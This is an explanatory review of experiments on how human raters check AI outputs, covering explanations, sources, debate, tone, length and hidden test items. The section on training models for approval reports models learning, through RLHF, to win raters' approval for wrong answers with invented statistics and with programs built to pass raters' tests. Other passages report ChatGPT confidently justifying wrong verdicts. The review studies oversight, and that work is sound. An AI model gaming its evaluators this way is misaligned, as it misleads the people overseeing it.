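Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check data that a model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The data covered five points per article, including the study's location, the technology used and the main finding. All of the model's answers were right, so the researchers had it write plausible false ones too. For a Scottish study that used camera traps, the false location was Alberta and the false technology was drones with thermal cameras. Each person judged 15 answers, of which an average of 30% were false.

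The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups of 54. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the third saw only a model's explanation of the answer. The groups' accuracy was similar, at 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8% respectively, and the differences could be due to chance. However, the article group accepted 71.5% of the answers, the paragraph group 64.7% and the explanation group 86.5%, when 70% of the answers were correct.

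These figures are enough to estimate both rates. If $A$ is the share of answers accepted, $P$ is accuracy, $H$ is the detection rate and $F$ is the false-alarm rate, then

$$A = 0.7(1-F) + 0.3(1-H), \qquad P = 0.7(1-F) + 0.3H$$

Adding the two equations gives the confirmation rate, and subtracting one from the other gives the detection rate:

$$1-F = \frac{A + P - 0.3}{1.4}, \qquad H = \frac{P - A + 0.3}{0.6}$$

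The last two columns use the signal detection formulas for discrimination and threshold.

| Shown to raters | Confirmation rate | Detection rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 91% | 74% | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| Three passages | 84% | 81% | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| Explanation | 98% | 40% | 1.8 | 1.15 |

People who read explanations missed about three in five false answers, while those who read passages missed about one in five. The ability to tell true answers from false ones was nearly the same in all three groups, so the explanations seem mostly to have made raters less willing to call an answer false.

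These estimates come from group averages, but they are consistent with the paper's own comparison of accuracy on false answers. In that comparison, the explanation group scored 1.18 standard deviations below the whole-article group and 1.78 below the passages group. The estimated gaps are 33 and 40 percentage points, which imply standard deviations in individual scores of about 28 and 23 points, respectively. Those values are plausible for people who each judged only four or five false answers.

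The explanations in this study were unusually one-sided. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify every answer, including the false ones, although it sometimes explained why a false answer was wrong instead. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it thought it was correct. Someone who believed every explanation would have accepted all the true answers and caught only the false ones that the model had rejected, which is close to the observed result. The study is good evidence that people follow a confident justification when they can't see the source, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a model told to look for errors.

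The groups were about equally accurate on short answers, such as a location, but on lists and summaries, people with explanations were less accurate than people with the whole article. People with passages accepted fewer of these longer answers than either other group, perhaps because the three paragraphs they saw often didn't cover everything in a list and they rejected what they couldn't confirm.

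### When the explanation is wrong

An earlier experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), shows how far people follow a mistaken explanation. It used 200 claims, half of them true, that people had written from Wikipedia to fool other players in a game. Eighty participants, 16 in each condition, judged 20 claims each. Their accuracy was 59% with the claim alone, 73% with ten Wikipedia passages, and 74% with an explanation by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

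ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table splits every group's accuracy by whether that verdict was right, even for groups that didn't see it.

| Shown to raters | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help, which shows over-reliance. Their 35% accuracy in these cases is not a detection rate, because ChatGPT's errors can include both false claims labeled true and true claims labeled false. Suppose raters judge 50 true and 50 false claims, and ChatGPT is wrong about 22 of them. If all 22 are false claims labeled true, the raters confirm 87% of the true claims and detect 64% of the false ones. If all 22 are true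 claims labeled false, they confirm 64% and detect 87%. The published figures are therefore consistent with raters accepting too many claims or rejecting too many.

The overall figures are more informative about discrimination. Because half of the claims were true, accuracy is the average of the two rates, so a change in threshold alone couldn't easily have raised it from 59% to 74%. If the raters had no bias towards answering "true" or "false", $d'$ rose from about 0.5 to 1.3. But they could have scored 78% by copying ChatGPT's verdict every time, so the explanations may have improved their judgement only by giving them a better-informed opinion to follow. Following the model's opinion is little use when raters are meant to find its mistakes.

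Some people did resist wrong explanations, and the reason they gave most often (in 41% of cases) was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then said he died in a Massachusetts town and was buried in a cemetery in the Bronx, New York.

Adding evidence doesn't necessarily undo the harm from a wrong explanation. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw both its explanation and the passages were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw only the passages, though with groups of 16 this gap is weak evidence. *Beyond Detection* (2025) found that wrong explanations from a system in which several models debate a claim could also undermine people's judgement, even beside a correct fact-check from the website Snopes.

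### Sources and visible contradictions

In a larger experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight yes/no or either/or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer included an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

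Participants gave their own final answers, so agreeing with a right answer counts here as confirming it, and disagreeing with a wrong answer counts as detecting the error. $d'$ and $c$ are calculated from the published averages.

| Shown with the answer | Confirmation rate | Detection rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
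| Sources | 73% | 32% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 23% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

A negative $d'$ means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so the wrong answer usually looked more plausible. The low detection rates are therefore a poor guide to ordinary questions, but the differences between rows are still useful. Sources raised $d'$ by about 0.5 and hardly changed the threshold. Explanations raised $d'$ by less than 0.2 and made people more willing to accept any answer.

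Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a source. When people did click, they detected 37% of the wrong answers, compared with 24% when they had sources but didn't click. They also accepted more of the right answers, 82% compared with 75%. Since people chose whether to click, these differences may partly come from more careful people clicking more often. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every citation a model produces.

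Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One example was the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People detected 30% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 17% of those with consistent ones. This suggests that visible contradictions help people detect wrong answers, but the researchers found the contradictions in the model's output instead of planting them, so the three questions may also have been easier in other ways.

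People are more likely to benefit from search results if they have to look at them. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 people rate the accuracy of nine answers on a scale of 1 to 5. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw Google's top three results, and a third had to search and upload a screenshot of what they found.

| Search results | True answers | Slightly false answers | Very false answers |
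|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Three shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Found by the rater | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

The gap between ratings of true and slightly false answers was 0.32 points without search results, 0.62 with results on the screen and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. Ratings of true answers did not fall, as they would have if the results had only made people more suspicious. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that an aid can help raters tell true answers from false ones. The improvement depended on good search results, about 91% of which contained a correct answer. Raters checking an obscure claim, or one that many websites get wrong, would probably gain less.

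### How much of the model's work to show

A fact-checking model's output can include search results, selected quotations, reasoning and a verdict. Jain and colleagues tested which of these help raters by showing different combinations to separate groups, averaging 72 people each, and comparing them with a group that worked unaided. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident.

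| Shown to raters | All sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate based on the other figures in the row and the AI's own accuracy of 60.5% on these sentences. Only the display with both quotations and search results clearly raised overall accuracy. It helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but it lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, which cancelled most of the gain. Search results without the selected quotations made almost no difference (68.7%), so it seems to have mattered that the AI picked out the relevant passages.

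Like the ChatGPT experiment, this one splits results by whether the AI was right, so it doesn't give confirmation and detection rates. The gain from quotations could have come entirely from true sentences or entirely from false ones. Still, quotations helped on sentences the AI judged correctly and didn't hurt on the others, which suggests that people were using the evidence and not just guessing the AI's opinion.

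Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much worse when the AI was wrong, even though every display warned them that the information could be misleading. This was still true when the researchers offered to double raters' hourly pay for judging at least 80% of their sentences correctly.

The benefit of quotations also disappeared as raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided raters judged 74.1% of the difficult sentences correctly, and quotations did not detectably improve accuracy. The full display, including the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. An aid that helps new crowd workers may therefore be useless or even harmful to trained staff, and a company would need to retest it as its raters improve.

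A follow-up study tested other kinds of help and found the same problem on a wider range of tasks. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, deceptive answers and plans for AI agents, and combined three people's answers to each item. One kind of help listed up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. Another divided the task into parts and filled in the ones the model was confident about.

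Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% unaided to 61.7% with the list and 64.5% with the divided task. But on the items that the model got wrong, accuracy fell from about 36% to 21% with the list and 22% with the divided task. People also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans and accepted more of the safe ones, which is what a higher threshold for rejecting a plan would produce. The list lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on a set of factual questions, probably in part because the assistant that wrote it had no web search. The study didn't isolate the effect of the aids, so differences between the groups may have contributed to these results.

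### Explanations for both sides

Showing raters an argument for each verdict can reduce over-reliance. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, one group read a single ChatGPT explanation supporting its verdict, and another read two, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, the group that read two explanations was right 56% of the time, compared with 35% for the group that read one. When the verdict was right, the group that read two was less accurate, at 73% compared with 87%.

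Raters were therefore 21 points more accurate with two-sided explanations than with a single explanation on claims that ChatGPT got wrong, and 14 points less accurate on claims it got right. If these differences stayed the same, two-sided explanations would give higher overall accuracy only when ChatGPT was right less than 60% of the time. It was right 78% of the time, so raters did better overall with the single explanation.

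The main difficulty is that a model can make a good case for a false claim by inventing support for it. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. He ranked fifth, but ChatGPT gave his rank as third in its explanation supporting the claim and as fifth in the one opposing it. Without a source, a rater has no good way to choose between them. In 42% of the reasons they gave, raters said they had compared how convincing the two sides were. In another 27%, both explanations had ended up supporting the same verdict, which made the choice easy.

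Jain and colleagues also tried a two-sided display, in which raters saw one full set of evidence and reasoning for "Accurate" and another for "Inaccurate". It caused no detectable over-reliance, but accuracy on the difficult sentences was 64.9%, slightly below that of unaided raters. Many raters may have ignored the display because it had twice as much text as any other. The researchers also hadn't trained the model to argue for both verdicts.

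A recent experiment with a stronger model had better results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people in five conditions. In one condition, people chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft, before and after reading a debate about it between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another, people questioned a single adviser that argued for whichever statement the researchers had assigned to it, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

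People had to choose one of two statements, so a general tendency to accept or reject claims couldn't affect their scores. The improvement is therefore evidence that they got better at telling true claims from false ones. It isn't strong evidence that debate works better than an adviser, because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and had more room to improve. After the intervention, the two groups were nine points apart, which could easily be chance with about 100 people in each condition.

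The form of help also affects whether combining raters' verdicts is useful. When Carro and colleagues combined the choices of several people who had read debates, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy reached 65.3%. But voting would lower accuracy if everyone read the same wrong explanation. For example, if each person has a 35% chance of being right, as in the ChatGPT experiment, and they judge independently, a majority of five will be right only 24% of the time.

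### Time saved and errors missed

Explanations are popular partly because they are quick to read. Si and colleagues found that people were about equally accurate overall with an explanation as with ten passages, but took 1.01 minutes per claim instead of 2.53. Whether the time saved is worthwhile depends on how serious the raters' errors are, and these are concentrated on claims that the model also gets wrong.

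The experiment by Irons and colleagues allows a fuller comparison because it gives the time per answer and enough information to estimate how often raters make each kind of mistake. The table applies the results to 100 answers, 30 of them false. The last column adds the checking time to the time lost to mistakes, assuming as before that a missed error wastes 90 minutes and a false alarm wastes 10.

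| Shown to raters | Checking time | False answers accepted | Correct answers flagged | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 76 min | 8 | 6 | 14 hours |
| Three passages | 55 min | 6 | 11 | 11 hours |
| Explanation | 42 min | 18 | 1 | 28 hours |

Replacing passages with explanations saves 13 minutes of checking and avoids about ten false alarms, but it lets through twelve more errors. With this much time lost to false alarms, explanations would save time overall only if each missed error wasted less than about nine minutes. If 10% of the answers were false and the two rates stayed the same, that limit would rise to about 34 minutes. Explanations may therefore be good enough for rough notes that someone will check again, but not for a dataset that other researchers will rely on.

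The checking times are approximate because the published times cover only correct verdicts. The three passages came from articles short enough for a simple word-matching system to find the right paragraphs. In a long technical report, the system might more often miss the sentence that settles the question, and raters would then flag more correct answers or have to open the document.

Aids don't always save time. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, every display made raters slower than working without one, and search results slowed them most. Those raters could already search the web themselves, so the displays gave them more to read without replacing a long document they would otherwise have had to read.

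## How fluency, length and a confident tone mislead raters

Style can also change how raters judge the same facts. It is a reasonable clue when the writer is a person, because someone who writes clumsily or hesitantly about a subject may not know it well. But language models usually write smoothly whether or not their facts are right. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers check 900 texts, most of them by language models. The workers found spelling or grammar mistakes in only about 1%, so fluency could hardly help them pick out the false ones. Fluency can still affect verdicts when the quality of the writing varies, which may be why Brassard and colleagues' raters judged polished explanations to be truer.

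### When a change of tone hides errors

A rater with a $d'$ of 1.68 and a neutral threshold judges 80% of correct answers and 80% of false answers correctly. If a confident tone raises the rater's threshold by 0.5 and a hesitant tone lowers it by 0.5, the effect on accuracy depends on which answers sound confident.

| Tone of the answers | Confirmation rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| All neutral | 80% | 80% |
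| All confident | 91% | 63% |
| False ones confident, correct ones hesitant | 63% | 63% |
| Correct ones confident, false ones hesitant | 91% | 91% |

If every answer sounds confident, the rater accepts more true and false answers but tells them apart as well as before. If only the false answers sound confident, $d'$ falls from 1.68 to 0.68, although the rater reacts to tone the same way. If only the correct answers sound confident, tone is useful information, and removing it would make the rater less accurate. To tell these cases apart, researchers need the rates at which raters accept true and false claims in each tone, ideally using the same claims written in different ways.

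### Confident and cautious answers

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone. Five models wrote a total of 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. In hidden instructions, the researchers told the models to write assertively, cautiously, simply or in complex language, or didn't specify a style. Crowd workers then answered a yes/no question about each type of error. The researchers marked errors in a smaller sample themselves to estimate how many there were.

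The table leaves out texts in which the model refused the request. The last column gives the highest detection rate the crowd workers could have had, assuming all their flags were right and the researchers' sample was typical.

| Instruction to the model | Texts with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
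| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages fit counts of 6 errors in 48 cautious texts and 14 in 57 assertive ones. That difference could be due to chance, so the assertive texts may not have been less accurate, but crowd workers clearly missed most of the errors in them. The researchers also expected tone to matter, so they were not neutral judges.

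These totals don't show whether tone lowered discrimination or moved the threshold, because they don't show which of the crowd workers' flags were right. If $d'$ was 1 for both tones, the threshold was about 1.2 for cautious texts and 2.0 for assertive ones. If the threshold was 2.0 for both, $d'$ was about 4.4 for cautious texts and 0 for assertive ones. Crowd workers are very unlikely to have a $d'$ of 4.4, so a higher threshold probably explains at least part of the effect.

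Content may also explain some of it. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer factual statements, so the models had fewer chances to be wrong. Complex language had no clear effect. Crowd workers found factual errors in 4.4% of the complex texts and 5.1% of the simple ones.

The experiment also tests some common remedies, including blinding, which means hiding information that might bias raters. The crowd workers never saw the instructions about tone, but they could still see the tone in the text. Blinding can stop raters from favouring a company or model they like, but it can't remove a bias that comes from the wording.

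Tone can still affect accuracy ratings when raters judge accuracy separately from other qualities, which is another proposed remedy. It did so in a study by Hosking and colleagues, who used a separate question for each type of error and asked raters to judge each one independently where possible. In their first experiment, they also showed raters some texts that answered a different request. Raters correctly marked these texts as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. Their bad overall impression of the texts had apparently affected how they judged the facts.

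When raters checked a text for specific errors before scoring its overall quality, their overall scores matched those errors more closely than the scores of raters who judged only overall quality. A developer who needs a single score is therefore better off having raters check for errors first, even if tone influences what they find.

Raters also had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but most can't have checked much. They earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, the rater had to read a request and two texts and look for seven types of error in each text.

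### Warmth and optional checking

A friendly tone can have a similar effect. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that people agreed with a chatbot's wrong answers more often when its tone was warm. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people also trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Whether people had a higher threshold for rejecting answers or were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones depends on whether they also accepted more of the right answers.

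Liao and Sundar suggest that tools for checking a chatbot can make users more sceptical. But in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people still relied on the chatbot when they had such tools. Whether they used the tools depended mostly on the person, as some always checked and others never did.

An optional search button may therefore do little for the raters who most need it. A stricter rule would require every rater to record a source and the passage that settles the claim, as Niwa and colleagues' raters usually did. Nahar and colleagues' experiment supports such a rule, because having to search helped people tell true answers from false ones. Neither study varied the tone of the text, so they don't show whether requiring evidence removes the influence of tone.

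### Short, medium and long explanations

A longer explanation could help raters by giving them more material in which to notice a mistake, but it could also hinder them because it takes more effort to read and can look more thorough. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals judge GPT-5's answers to 15 questions from a reasoning test. Each answer had an explanation and a yes/no conclusion, and was 42 to 150 words long.

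One question was whether a statement about free speech in modern society depended on the assumption that free speech had not always been important to democracy. GPT-5 generated an explanation that the statement made no claim about history, followed by the correct conclusion, "no". In seven of the 15 answers, the researchers planted an error by changing the conclusion but not the explanation. In this example, a sound argument for "no" would end with the answer "yes".

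The researchers sorted the answers into three groups by length and estimated how often people judged each kind correctly. The last two columns are calculated from those estimates using the signal detection formulas.

| Length | Confirmation rate | Detection rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 25% | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 81% | 54% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Long | 80% | 31% | 0.3 | 0.7 |

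Taken at face value, the difference is mainly in discrimination. People were better at both tasks with medium-length answers than with short ones, which a change in threshold alone can't produce. Friedman and colleagues had predicted this result.

But the evidence that length caused it is weak. Each length covered different questions, because the researchers didn't write short and long versions of the same answer. There were also only seven false answers across the three lengths, so one unusually easy question in the medium group could account for much of its lead. The statistical model allowed for differences in difficulty between questions, but with so few questions it can't reliably separate difficulty from length. The uncertainty ranges for the three detection rates also overlap.

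The low detection rates are more convincing than the differences between them. Participants accepted about half of the false medium-length answers and about 70% or more of the other false answers, although each one contradicted its own explanation. Some participants noticed the contradiction, and one wrote that the breakdown seemed fine "but then there is a switch at the end".

Judging one claim at a time should reduce the influence of length, because each claim gets its own verdict however much text surrounds it. Researchers can also reword the claims neutrally to remove a confident or friendly tone, but they have to keep any words that express doubt. "The Golden Gate Bridge may have opened in 1936" is a weaker claim than "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1936", and a rater who sees only the second version will judge something the model didn't write. Splitting the text into claims would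 also have hidden the errors in this experiment unless researchers had separately asked raters whether the conclusion followed from the explanation.

### What happens when models train on approval

When style misleads raters, it matters more if developers train models on their verdicts, because the model can learn whatever wins approval. Hosking and colleagues found that people's overall quality scores rose with a text's assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). They also found that Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), was more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. The models differed in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that RLHF was responsible.

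Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect directly by comparing the same models before and after RLHF. One model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs. The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model on people's ratings of similar arguments and another on votes from Arena's public comparisons. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

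The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but raters accepted many more of their wrong outputs. Accepting one more wrong output raises both the approval rate $A$ and the raters' error rate $E$, while accepting one more correct output raises $A$ and lowers $E$. If the model's accuracy stays the same, then

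$$\text{change in correct outputs accepted} = \frac{\Delta A - \Delta E}{2}, \qquad \text{change in wrong outputs accepted} = \frac{\Delta A + \Delta E}{2}$$

Both are shares of all outputs. The last two columns of the table apply these formulas to the published changes. The columns before them show how often raters accepted an output when it was wrong.

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted, before | After | Correct and accepted, change in points | Wrong and accepted, change in points |
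|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | −5 | +11 |
| Questions, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +1 | +8 |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 0 | +14 |

Nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. If training had only made raters more willing to accept any output, they should have accepted more correct ones too. This result is the best evidence among these studies that a change in the text can make raters worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. With the model trained on ratings of arguments, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

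The raters didn't know whether an output came from before or after training, which is further evidence that blinding doesn't help when the problem is in the text. They also hadn't become less careful, since they used the full three minutes per question in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Depending on the task, between 71% and 90% of them made more mistakes on the outputs from after training, so the result can't be due to a few gullible people.

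According to raters' comments, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or self-contradictory before training. Afterwards they were more consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence. In a question about open-access research journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the rater agreed because of them. The model's programs also became harder to read and better at passing raters' own tests. One program written after training passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the version from before training failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

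Time pressure probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words), too long to read carefully in three minutes, so raters had to rely on the model's argument or search the passage for parts of it. The models were also small ones from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much current models would mislead raters who had more time. *Justified or Just Convincing?* found a similar problem with stronger models but did not isolate the effect of training.

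Requiring evidence would have caught the invented statistics, since they appeared nowhere in the passage. It would have helped less when the trained model selectively quoted real sentences to support a wrong answer. A rater who only checks that a quotation is genuine would accept such an argument, so raters also have to look for evidence against the answer.

Changing the training signal worked better than any of these remedies. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness instead of approval, accuracy improved and the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. Developers can do this only if they already have reliable labels, which for most open-ended questions must come from slower, more careful raters.

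### Whether a missed error causes any doubt

Telling raters to be more suspicious can help only if false content causes them at least a little more doubt than correct content. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, looked for signs of this in brain activity by recording electrical signals from the scalps of 27 people checking descriptions of pictures. Each person saw a picture for six seconds, read a model's sentence about it one word at a time, and decided whether the two matched. Half of the 120 sentences contained a hallucination, here meaning a detail that didn't match the picture.

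People were right 84% of the time. They caught between 86% and 91% of the false sentences, depending on the type of error, so they must have accepted only about 80% of the correct ones. False words that people caught produced a stronger brain response than correct words did, starting within about a tenth of a second, but the response to those they missed did not differ significantly from the response to correct words. A classifier trained on the recordings could distinguish caught errors from correct sentences almost perfectly (an area under the curve of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance), but it did no better than chance with missed errors.

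The missed errors may have caused no doubt at all, in which case lowering the threshold would make raters reject more correct sentences without catching more of these errors. Or they may have caused some doubt, but too little to reach the threshold. With the detection and confirmation rates in this experiment, signal detection theory predicts that the average missed error causes about a quarter as much extra doubt as the average caught one. Each person missed only about seven sentences, so the recordings could easily have failed to show a difference that small.

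Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may have registered some of the errors they missed without becoming aware of them. About 400 milliseconds after a word appears, the brain usually responds more strongly if the word doesn't fit its context. At that point, responses to missed and caught errors did not differ significantly. However, responses to missed errors also did not differ significantly from responses to correct words, so the brain recordings don't show whether people registered the errors they missed.

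The researchers also suggest that people miss errors in fluent writing because it doesn't prompt them to check as they usually would. Their experiment didn't test this, because all the sentences came from the same model and none were deliberately clumsy. Showing people the same false details in polished and awkward sentences would test it. People also judged each sentence after the picture had disappeared, so they may have missed some errors because they didn't remember the picture. Letting raters look at the picture again while they read would prevent that kind of miss, however fluent the sentence was.

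## How the raters themselves are checked

Raters can agree and still be wrong, so researchers check their accuracy in other ways. They plant items with known answers among those being rated, ask experts to settle disputed labels, or publish the labels so that others can challenge them with evidence.

### Hidden test items

A hidden test item looks like the rest of the work, so raters can't take special care over it. An attention check is easier to pass because it tests only whether someone is reading. Crowd workers in *RoFT* (2020) had to find the point where a text switched from human to machine writing, and one example in ten included an instruction to choose a particular answer. About a quarter of the workers failed this check, and removing their annotations left 1,848 of 3,244. The workers who passed could still have been poor at the task.

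*DeepFact*, by Huang and colleagues, is a study of specialists checking AI research reports. The researchers made 143 hidden test items that required real checking, 120 of them by altering sentences from the reports to copy the kinds of error that research systems had made in a pilot.

| Stage where the error arises | Original sentence | Altered sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting sources | Credits one finding about antibiotic resistance to Guo and another to Forsberg | Swaps the two names |
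| Analysing them | About one bacterial cell in 1,000 carries a resistance gene | One cell in 300 does |
| Generalising | Perseverance is among the factors linked to language learners' listening scores | Perseverance is the main factor, and motivation and age matter little |

This method takes little work because the researchers only have to confirm that their change introduced an error, rather than research the whole subject. For the 23 true items, they chose sentences with a citation and a narrow claim, such as a single statistic. A language model and then a person checked that the cited source supported each sentence.

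About a month after the work ended, the researchers showed the specialists the test items, the intended answers, and how the items had been made. The specialists agreed with 99.3% of the answers. This is weaker evidence than if they had judged the items without seeing the answers, but it does make it unlikely that many of the altered sentences were accidentally true.

### What the 60.8% shows

Working alone, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 test items correctly (60.8%). This looks worse than rejecting every item, which would have scored 84% because 120 were false. Huang and colleagues had planned four false items for every true one, and with that ratio rejecting every item would have scored 80%.

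The comparison depends on how the researchers scored the specialists' labels. Specialists could label a claim supported, inconclusive or contradictory. Huang and colleagues merge the last two into "unsupported" when they score models, and the test items also have only two kinds of answer, so the researchers probably scored the specialists the same way. If they instead required the exact label, some of the "wrong" verdicts could be cases where a specialist labelled an altered claim inconclusive when the expected label was contradictory.

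Assuming two-way scoring, the total implies that the specialists missed between 27% and 47% of the 120 altered claims. They flagged 64 (53%) if they accepted all 23 true items, and 87 (73%) if they accepted none of them. They missed this many even though they had chosen the reports they felt surest about and knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

The specialists' accuracy on ordinary claims could have been higher than their 60.8% on the test, because only 27% of the ordinary claims were unsupported, according to the final labels. A rater who accepts every true claim and catches 53% of false ones would get the same test score and judge 87% of the ordinary claims correctly. A rater who accepts 78% of true claims and catches 58% of false ones would also score 60.8% on the test, but would judge 73% of the ordinary claims correctly. Both estimates assume that natural errors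 are as hard to find as planted ones.

The sample of people was also small. Each specialist chose three reports and the test set has 15, so the result probably comes from five people with about 29 test items each. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ items, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is about 9 percentage points for one specialist. Two people whose scores differ by 15 points could easily be equally good. Hidden items in these numbers are useful for checking a group, but not for ranking its members.

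### Medical trainees and ChatGPT's errors

Reporting both rates would have removed much of this uncertainty. *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) reports them for 137 trainee general practitioners in China, who judged ChatGPT-4o's answers to medical exam questions and its explanations. Senior doctors had decided beforehand which were right, and half of the items contained an error. The trainees could answer "correct", "incorrect" or "uncertain", and they worked in group sessions, which prevented them from looking things up.

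The trainees' overall accuracy was 55.0%. The paper's abstract describes this as accuracy in detecting hallucinations, but the median trainee rejected only 26% of the false items, while accepting 86% of the correct ones. The paper gives an average $d'$ of 0.39, which means the trainees could barely tell correct items from false ones. The median rates also imply a high threshold for rejecting an item, about 0.9.

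The trainees' 55.0% and the specialists' 60.8% look similar only because the two tests contained different shares of false items. If the trainees had kept the same accuracy on true items and on false items in a test with *DeepFact*'s mix, they would have scored about 36%. In the full exam, ChatGPT's answer and explanation were both right for 299 of 386 questions. With that mix, the trainees would have scored about 72%, less than the 77% they would have got by accepting everything.

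### Labels that a model can challenge

Huang and colleagues used the specialists' labels as a starting point and let AI systems challenge them. Their procedure, called Audit-then-Score, has five steps:

1. **Challenge.** A model checks every claim and disputes any label it disagrees with.
2. **Evidence.** For each dispute, the model submits its own verdict with reasons and sources.
3. **Ruling.** An auditor, here the specialist, compares the model's case with the reasons for the current label and accepts the change only if the model's case is stronger.
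4. **New label.** Accepted changes go into a new, numbered version of the test set.
5. **Score.** The researchers score the model against the new version.

Labels are checked before models are scored, because otherwise a model would lose a point for being right when the label is wrong. Each label is recorded with a written reason, so anyone who later challenges it can dispute that specific reason. Anyone reporting a result has to say which version of the labels they used.

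The specialists went through one round alone and three rounds of challenges, each from a stronger system than the last. The first system was SmolAgents, a general-purpose research agent. The other two were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, which searches for documents and then queries each one in detail.

| Round | Challenger | Test items right | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
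|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | about 86% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The final score is 130 of 143, more than a rater could get by rejecting everything. With two-way scoring, the specialists must have caught at least 89% of the altered claims by the end, compared with at most 73% at the start. The totals don't show whether their confirmation rate rose or fell.

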